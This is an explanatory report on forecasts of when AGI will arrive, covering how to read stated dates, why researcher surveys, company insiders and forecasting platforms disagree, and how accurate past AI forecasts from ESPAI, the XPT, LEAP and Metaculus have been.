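The year in a scenario's title may not be its team's median forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggests thinking of the scenario as "80th percentile fast", which would mean about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly, rather than the 50% implied by treating 2027 as the team's median.

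Several newspapers made a version of this mistake when they reported on the team's later forecasts. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with new medians or model outputs. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, so measuring the delay from 2027 makes it look about a year longer than it was.

The most likely year usually comes before the median because arrival distributions have long late tails. Forethought reproduces Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

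For a lognormal curve, the most likely wait equals the median wait multiplied by e^(−*σ*²). Suppose a company head said on 1 January 2026 that AGI would come in 2029, and the analyst takes this to mean mid-2029, 3.5 years away. If 2029 is the median, no conversion is needed. If it is the most likely year and the curve is as narrow as Clark's (*σ* = 0.607), the median wait is 3.5 × e^(0.607²), or 5.1 years, which puts the median in early 2031. With *σ* = 1, which is still slightly narrower than the curve through Lifland's first two points, the median is in mid-2035.

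There is no reliable way to tell whether a speaker who names a date means the median or the most likely year. On an August 2026 podcast, Lifland said the *AI 2027* team had tried to write what was "most likely", and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). If someone who builds forecasting models for a living leaves that open, a chief executive in an interview has probably never considered it. The research on "likely" amounts gives some reason to suspect that speakers mean the most likely year. Treating a bare date as the median is a reasonable starting point, but the speaker's true median is more likely to fall after that date than before it.

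### A procedure for coding remarks

1. Copy the exact wording from the speaker's own text or a transcript, with the date on which they said it. The Decoder's paraphrase of Clark shows how easily a report can add an ambiguity.
2. Record the event in the speaker's terms, along with any conditions. Leave the conversion to AGI for later, so that errors in it don't get mixed up with errors in reading the remark.
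3. Turn the words into points, with a low and a high value for each. "Likely by" a date could be 55% to 90%, and "could" 5% to 50%. Enter a bare year as the middle of that year, once as the median and once as the most likely year. Record company goals without assigning them a probability.
4. Fit a Weibull and a lognormal curve, and add a third version in which progress slows after the last stated date. Check all of them against anything else the speaker said, as with Clark's remark about 2026.
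5. Report the range for each quantile. For Clark's forecast of automated AI research, this gives a median between late July and late August 2028 and a 90% date between 2030 and 2048.

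## Why do surveys give the latest dates, insiders the earliest, and platforms something between?

The order probably comes mostly from who joins each group and how long people expect recent trends to last. Differences in question wording explain part of the gap between surveys and platforms, but not why insiders give even earlier dates. Early access to new systems seems to account for months of the difference, not decades. There is surprisingly little good evidence about the effect of hype.

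### Different events

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. If this is right, the gaps should shrink once everyone forecasts the same event.

ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, while Metaculus' first general AI system has to pass only four tests, so HLMI should come later even if the two groups agree about AI progress. How much later is a guess. In the winter of 2024–25, Metaculus' medians for its weakly general and first general systems were December 2026 and April 2030, a little over three years apart. If HLMI comes after another gap of that size, the Metaculus crowd would expect it in about 2033. The difference in definitions would then leave unexplained eight or nine of the 12 years between the platform's 2030 and the researchers' 2042. If HLMI is two such gaps away,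 about five years would remain unexplained.

The XPT gives a firmer lower bound on real disagreement. Its milestone was easier than Metaculus' first general AI system, so forecasts for it should have been earlier. Yet Hadshar reports a median of 2046 for the XPT's experts, six years later than Metaculus' median on the same day. The experts therefore disagreed with Metaculus by at least six years, and the superforecasters by at least 20.

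Definitions explain even less of why insiders give earlier dates than platforms. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, which is much harder intellectually than passing Metaculus' tests. Yet his remarks of early 2025 imply a median around autumn 2027, more than two years before the platform's. Metaculus' milestone could plausibly be the harder one only because of its robotics test.

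### Different fieldwork dates

When everyone's predicted dates are moving earlier, old survey answers will look late next to new platform forecasts. The fair comparison for ESPAI's latest round is with Metaculus forecasts from December 2024. For the Metaculus question about the first general AI system, the nearest dated forecast is from February 2025. 80,000 Hours gives a median of 2033 for February 2026 and says it had risen by two years over the previous year, which implies about 2031 in early 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also lists 2031 but doesn't say when that forecast was made.

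| Source | When they answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" (from a curve fitted to his remarks) | January and February 2025 | Autumn 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Early 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| ESPAI, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| ESPAI, FAOL | December 2024 | 2098 |

The researchers' and the platform's forecasts were therefore 11 or 12 years apart in the same winter. Comparing ESPAI's 2042 with Metaculus' median from October 2026 gives almost the same gap, but only by coincidence, because the Metaculus median shifted later by about three years during 2025 and has since moved most of the way back. The same comparison in October 2025 would have given a gap of about nine years.

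LEAP's results also suggest that stale answers don't explain why surveys give later dates. Its experts answered about 16 months after ESPAI's researchers, yet their date is about twice as far from the platform's as ESPAI's was. Without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, the LEAP experts' median is about 2057, while Metaculus' was October 2032 that July.

Nobody knows what the researchers ESPAI surveyed would say now. Their median date became five years earlier in the 14 months before December 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026, which would remove most of the gap. But it had shifted by only two years in the six years before 2022, so the recent pace may not be a good guide.

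### What LEAP finds when everyone answers the same question

Neither explanation applies to LEAP, because its groups answer the same questions in the same weeks. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 wave, except the last two rows, which come from the 2025 waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
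| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in human working time | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Score in 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% | – | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | – | 10% |

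The public usually expects the slowest progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a lot. A randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, which presumably means about 58% of the time instead of 50%. Disagreement among experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

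The most useful evidence for explaining the usual order comes from LEAP, whose 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry, some of them important technical staff at frontier AI companies. In the 2025 waves, differences between these subgroups were small and rarely statistically significant. (The institute's post on the spring 2026 wave gives no such breakdown for AGI dates.) If working at an AI company made people expect AGI much sooner, for whatever reason, one would expect larger differences between the subgroups.

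Perhaps the gap is between a few leaders who speak in public and almost everyone else, including many of their own staff, rather than between industry and academia. LEAP's "industry" group may also include too few frontier employees to show a difference, or those who join the panel may be unusually cautious. An AGI date for frontier staff alone would do much to settle this.

A smaller survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues also asked several groups the same question, about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. The respondents were 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry, 25 from policy) and 38 superforecasters. Klement writes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the answers were fairly similar, but that AI experts and the public leaned towards rapid progress and superforecasters towards slow.

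The groups differed more about the economy. Klement says that, even if progress was rapid, only "AI industry insiders" expected growth above 4% a year, and he suspects them of talking up their own business. But by his own account the researchers had merged the industry specialists with the policy experts, so nearly half of these "insiders" weren't from industry.

Superforecasters also have no fixed place in the order. In the XPT, their date was 14 years later than the experts'. In LEAP's 2025 waves they still expected slightly less progress than the experts, but by spring 2026 they gave an earlier date for AGI. Who counts as an expert may explain part of this. The XPT's experts included specialists in existential risk, many of whom probably chose that work because they expect powerful AI soon, while LEAP's include economists. However, the XPT's nine AI specialists also gave 2046, so the risk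 specialists can't be the whole explanation, though nine is a tiny sample.

### Selection

A group can forecast early AGI because people who already expect it early are more likely to join. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI around 2030 and the other 800 expect it around 2050. If half of the first group but only 5% of the second go to work for AI companies, the companies employ 100 people from the first group and 40 from the second. The median forecast would then be 2030 among their staff and 2050 among all 1,000 researchers, even though nobody learned anything from working there.

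80,000 Hours suspects this of both company leaders and Metaculus users. If it is right, people with similar skills but different levels of interest in AI should give different dates.

Two groups of superforecasters provide a rough test. Samotsvety, which follows AI closely, gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050 in January 2023, despite setting a harder Turing test. The XPT superforecasters, most of whom have no special connection to AI, had given a median of 2060 three months earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may explain some of the difference. People interested in AI also know more about it, so an early date could come from knowledge instead of selection.

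LEAP's superforecasters have at least as much experience of scored forecasting as the typical Metaculus user, yet their date for AGI is 2047, while Metaculus's is in the early 2030s. Forecasting practice therefore probably doesn't explain why Metaculus's date is earlier. Its users' interest in AI is a more likely explanation, though the LEAP and Metaculus questions differ.

Enthusiasm for the subject is less of a problem in surveys of researchers. Grace reports that only 10.3% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a particular interest". Metaculus could easily put the same question to the people who forecast on its AGI questions and test directly whether those with little interest in the subject give later dates.

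Insiders' forecasts go through a further round of selection, because most insiders never say anything in public. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Newspapers that quote whichever executive has the most striking date select in much the same way, but unlike Palisade, they rarely disclose it.

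### Access to unreleased systems

Insiders see new systems first. If this is why their dates are earlier, outsiders who learn the same facts should move their own dates earlier, and the gap between the two groups' dates should be about as long as the companies' private lead.

LEAP's spring 2026 wave happened to measure something close to that lead. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success was about 1.5 hours, on METR's measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. On a steady path from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, AI would have reached that level in early December, so a model that already existed was about seven months ahead of what outside experts expected.

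Seven months matters a lot if AGI is two years away, but it can't explain why one group says 2027 and another says 2042. Access to unreleased models could explain that gap only if insiders inferred far more from them than their test scores, for example that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Researchers could test this by showing that kind of evidence to an economist who expects AGI around 2060 and seeing how far her date moves.

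Access also can't explain the disagreement that RAND's authors describe among colleagues who see the same data.

### Incentives

Company leaders raise money and recruit staff partly on the promise that AGI is near. If this is why they give early dates, they should sound more cautious in private than in public, and people who leave the companies should give later dates.

The little evidence available mostly suggests that insiders play down their views in public rather than exaggerate them. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he said both companies downplay the potential power of what they are building. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he insists that staff fears are "not a marketing stunt" and says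 many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press to sound sensible.

If he is right, leaders understate their beliefs in public. But he is one person, and he was talking about power and danger more than dates. Leaders could easily play down the danger of AI while exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better test, because he gave dates both before and after leaving OpenAI. In February 2024, while he worked there, his median was about three years away. By April 2025, when he no longer had a salary from OpenAI or access to its unreleased models, his median had moved about a year later, to 2028. However, he now leads a project known for short timelines, which brings its own incentives.

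Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology CEOs update their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. This could be tested against the CEOs' past predictions.

Insiders who are pessimistic about the *consequences* of AI mostly fit the usual order, though they may look like exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Since extinction from AI requires very capable AI, he must give at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036. The researchers ESPAI surveyed gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so on this evidence alone his dates could be later than theirs.

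The real exceptions are people in the industry who expect AGI late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. Mechanize isn't a frontier developer, but Erdil still has a financial interest in AI.

On this account, academics have the opposite incentive, because an early prediction can fail and embarrass them during their careers, while a late one can't. That may affect what professors say in interviews, but it is a weak explanation for ESPAI's late dates, because ESPAI doesn't publish anyone's answers under their name. A different problem with ESPAI is that AI Impacts pays respondents the same amount however carelessly they answer.

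Scoring also pushes platform dates earlier, because Metaculus can't score a forecast until the question resolves. A forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 70% chance of coming later, but care only about points she can earn in the next ten years. If AGI comes after 2035, her forecast won't affect her score in that time. Her best strategy is therefore to forecast as if AGI were certain to arrive by 2035, which would put her reported median around 2031. Few people are likely to be so calculating, and nobody has measured the effect.

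Scoring doesn't seem to explain why the XPT's superforecasters gave late dates for advanced AI. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say and so might pull everyone towards a conventional, late answer. But the organisers offered superforecasters and AI specialists the same incentives, and over the tournament the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% while the spread among the specialists grew by 35%. In the follow-up survey, which offered no rewards, the superforecasters still gave AGI by 2070 about half the experts' probability, 13% against 25%.

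### Base rates and trends

Two people with the same information and no stake in the answer can still disagree about how much weight to give a trend. Some forecasters start from base rates, such as how often similar predictions have come true. In the XPT, the teams' arguments for later dates included the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI and the complaint that others were anchoring too much on recent progress. Other forecasters extrapolate from the current trend. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the AI Futures Project switched to a newer version of METR's data in early 2026 and added newly evaluated models.

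If this explanation is right, the groups should agree about the near future, because the trend has little time to change, and disagree more and more after that. LEAP found this pattern. All three groups expected AI to handle software tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts imply that this length doubles about every seven months, which would bring it to eight hours around September 2027. Extending the public's forecast in the same way gives the end of 2027.

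But the groups said 2028, 2030 and 2037. All of them expected the trend to slow after 2026, the superforecasters only a little and the public almost to a halt. Nearly all of the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public therefore comes from their different expectations of the trend after 2026. The second question covers tasks of eight hours *or more*, which could make it somewhat harder.

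Epoch AI's results suggest the same thing. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups seem to disagree about what follows from better benchmark scores, and one year's scores can't settle that.

These habits are harder to match to the groups. In LEAP, superforecasters trusted METR's trend more than the experts did, even though superforecasters are supposed to be the ones who rely on base rates. Skill alone doesn't explain the differences either. When LEAP compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, neither group consistently expected more progress.

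Doubts about current methods don't always lead to late dates either. In the Cybernews survey that Playtech reported, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said it already exists or will exist within five years, so at least 18% must have said both.

Many people both extrapolate from trends and leave room for being wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He bases the early part of the forecast on METR's trend and similar evidence. The part after 2045 is mostly room for being wrong about everything, and for the view of some smart people that AI is a normal technology. This puts his median between the insiders' dates and the surveys'.

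### Why platforms fall in between

Platform forecasters may be doing the same thing on a larger scale, by averaging the survey and insider forecasts they read. If so, they give the surveys little weight. With Amodei at late 2027 and ESPAI at 2042, a platform median of 2030 or 2031 corresponds to weights of roughly 20% on the survey and 80% on the insider. But forecasters can also read a forecast and disagree with it instead of averaging it in, as some XPT participants did when they cited Metaculus only to say that it is too optimistic about AI.

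Averaging implies that a new survey should move the platform's median even when nothing has happened in AI. AI Impacts published the latest round of ESPAI in September 2026, and Metaculus' median came forward by almost two years between July and October. But at a weight of 20%, ESPAI's shift from 2047 to 2042 would account for only one of those years, and there was plenty of other AI news in those months. Metaculus could test this properly by showing the latest survey to a random half of its forecasters before they update.

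A mixed membership would produce the same median even if no forecaster averaged the two groups' views. Some users might think like insiders and others like the typical ESPAI respondent, with few in the middle. The community prediction combines everyone's forecasts, so telling the two explanations apart would require each forecaster's own median. Averaging should give a single cluster around 2031, while a mixed membership should give one cluster in the late 2020s and another in the 2040s.

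Another possibility is that platforms update faster, since people can change a forecast on any day and AI Impacts has run its survey, ESPAI, only four times. Metaculus' median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2040 in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ESPAI's median barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then dropped by 17 years over the next two rounds. By December 2024 it was 2042, about where Metaculus' median had been two years earlier.

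If surveys follow platforms two years behind, an ESPAI round held now should give a date close to 2030. A result near 2040 would be strong evidence against this explanation. LEAP is already some evidence against it, because its experts had also had time to catch up and still said 2050.

The simplest explanation is that the platform's criteria are easier to meet than the survey's and harder than what insiders have in mind. Metaculus's criteria are easier than those for HLMI in the ESPAI survey, which probably accounts for several years of the gap. It is doubtful that they are harder than the insiders' criteria, given how much Amodei expects of "powerful AI". Metaculus could test how much the criteria matter by posting ESPAI's HLMI question word for word. If its forecasters answered 2042, the difference in criteria would explain the whole gap with the surveyed researchers. If they answered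 2033, the two groups would still disagree by about nine years.

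## How accurate have surveys, superforecasters and platforms been on AI questions?

Most groups have underestimated how quickly AI's benchmark scores would rise. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, and both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But researchers surveyed in 2016 did fairly well on concrete milestones, and Metaculus forecasters have overestimated progress on some questions and underestimated it on others. Each of these results rests on a few dozen questions, and forecasters who get one question wrong tend to get related ones wrong too.

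### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Take three questions from a survey about AI progress in 2025, which 421 people answered and Epoch AI analysed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's official risk level would rise for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rose, so the average score is

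[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.26.

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.21 on average (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), and nobody can expect to do better without more information. Two groups' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

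To score a forecast of a date, one can treat each year as a separate yes-or-no question ("will it have happened by then?") and average the Brier scores. Metaculus used the continuous version, the *continuous ranked probability score*, to review its own forecasts of dates and quantities.

Suppose Gita gives an event a 10% chance by the end of 2024, 30% by 2025, 60% by 2026 and 90% by 2027. If it happens in 2026, her scores for the four years are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.07. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2025, only the first two years count, and her provisional average is 0.05. But someone who thinks the event is impossible would have a perfect provisional score of 0. Scores for events that haven't happened yet therefore favor people who expect late dates.

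### Why scoring only past events misleads

Scoring only the events that have happened creates the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of 40 events is equally likely to happen in any of the next 20 years. Her median date for each is ten years away. After five years, about ten of the events will have happened, all at least five years before her median. Anyone who checked only those ten would conclude that her forecasts were much too late, although she had the probabilities right.

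Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, had this problem with 41 questions about dates. Only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the community's median forecast and five so early that forecasters had given them less than a 25% chance of happening by then. That looks like strong evidence that Metaculus's predicted dates were too late.

Dillon then looked at all 41 questions and asked how many the community had expected to resolve by that point.

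| Community's chance that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

If these probabilities were accurate, about six to eight of the 11 events in the last three rows should have happened, but only four had. So forecasters, if anything, expected events slightly too soon. The evidence is weak, because one of the unresolved questions in the last row arguably should have resolved, and the first row is hard to interpret without knowing whether its forecasts were closer to 1% or 24%.

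The same problem affects any article listing AI milestones that arrived "years ahead of schedule", unless it also lists the milestones that were due but didn't arrive.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The XPT provides the best comparison between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and experts made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Their subjects included AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

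Four of the AI results were particularly surprising. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The percentages below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

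| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave a higher probability to all four results. The Brier score understates this difference when forecasters considered an event very unlikely. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both very poor, although the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

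Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Climate technology may partly explain this, because both groups expected it to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off.

| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
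| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On both AI and climate, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it. The resolved questions can't separate these explanations, because AI progress was fast throughout the period.

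People with expertise or forecasting practice did better than people with neither. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even these medians didn't beat the extrapolated trend.

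The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP is newer and most of its questions are still open, but some are partly settled because they concern the best score AI will have reached by a given date. That score can't fall, so a forecast below the current best is already too low.

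In late 2025, LEAP asked forecasters how well AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

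This is less dramatic than it sounds because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. When the panel answered, no model had solved more than one of them, though the top four had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 corresponds to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 beat it by three. The forecast was clearly too low, but with so few problems it's unclear by how much. A model that can really solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in twenty.

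Todd (2026) compares LEAP's groups on several other questions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is a panelist, so he is partly grading his own forecasts, but he reports his misses as well as his successes.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
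| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The clearest failure was on FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 40% a year before that. He did better on software tasks, where he predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026.

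Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The XPT supports ranking experts above superforecasters more strongly than LEAP does. In LEAP, superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast than experts on software tasks, and only the public's forecast had already proved too low by May. These are also questions that AI has passed early or is close to passing, so they have the selection problem that Dillon described. A fair test would score LEAP's groups on every question due by the end of 2026, including those where little happened.

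### Researchers' milestones

ESPAI asks researchers when AI will reach HLMI and when it will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) scored 32 such milestones from the 2016 survey, about six and a half years after researchers had answered. By his count, their forecasts implied that about nine would have happened by then, and ten had. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. It worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. So the researchers had the overall pace about right.

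They were less good at saying which milestones would come first. Eight had a median date within the five and a half years that Levermore scored. Four of these had happened:

- winning the World Series of Poker;
- sorting very large lists efficiently;
- grouping objects the system hadn't seen before;
- answering factual questions better than experts.

The other four hadn't, and were therefore later than forecast:

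- winning at *StarCraft*;
- winning at *Angry Birds*;
- winning at Atari games after 20 minutes of training;
- folding laundry as well as people do.

AI had already reached six milestones that researchers expected around 2026, including transcribing speech, writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. According to Levermore, AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

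A score of 0.21 is decent but not impressive. Someone who had given every milestone a 31% chance would have got the same score, though nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% of the milestones would be met. The grading is also partly subjective. In comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of the analysis, Levermore changed two of his gradings, including *StarCraft*, after readers objected. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought that sorting lists and writing Python shouldn't count, because the survey required a particular kind of neural network to do them in a particular way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* says AI started writing high-school essays in 2022, while Levermore doesn't think AI had earned high marks for one by February 2023. Still, the Asterisk article also concludes that the experts' overall expectations were "just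 right".

The 2022 round looks worse. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers then expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, a year later than respondents had predicted in 2016, despite six years of progress. By Levermore's grading, AI met the milestone soon after the 2022 survey. In the 2023 round, researchers said 2025, though 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do it already. Stein-Perlman's objection may explain some of this. If respondents noticed the strict conditions in the question, they were forecasting something harder than what ChatGPT does when asked for a sorting program. Many of them may also not have kept up with recent systems.

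It is too early to grade most of the 2023 round. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers gave 35 of 39 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years (by 2033). They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by 2028. If AI does these things early, the forecasts will immediately count as too slow, but they can't be judged too fast until the dates have passed.

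At least one forecast from December 2024 already looks far too late. Todd reports that the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution yet, and doing so could take years. LEAP's experts expected this sooner, but they had the advantage of answering later. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

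### Metaculus and paid forecasters

Metaculus has far more resolved AI questions than the surveys or panels. Its own review covers 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions about dates or quantities, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities (continuous score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
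| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to users with good track records and pushes the result away from 50%. A forecaster who knew nothing would answer 50% to every yes-or-no question and treat every possible date or quantity as equally likely.

Critics had called the community's yes-or-no forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. That is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it also means that many of its forecasts were close to 50% and so not very informative. The community did worse on forecasts made a year before the answer was known. It scored 0.254 on the 13 AI questions for which Metaculus published such a score, no better than always saying 50%.

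Dillon also checked whether the errors were in the slow or the fast direction, which these scores don't show. Of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the community expected about 17 to come true, and 11 did. On 16 questions about quantities, AI progress was faster than predicted eight times and slower eight times. But only two of the 16 answers fell inside the community's 50% intervals, rather than the expected eight, so the forecasters were more overconfident than biased on these questions.

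Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed a forecasting contest with prize money that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily have been chance.

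Prieto doubts that all of these questions were really about AI. The ones on computing power, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Almost all the forecasts resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, saw the same kind of error in a contest on AI benchmarks that he started in August 2021. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he reports that paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. They were close on a video-recognition benchmark and slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Google published the MATH result on the last day that counted, so the MATH forecast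 would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Not every group has underestimated progress on benchmarks. The 2025 survey's 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
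| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
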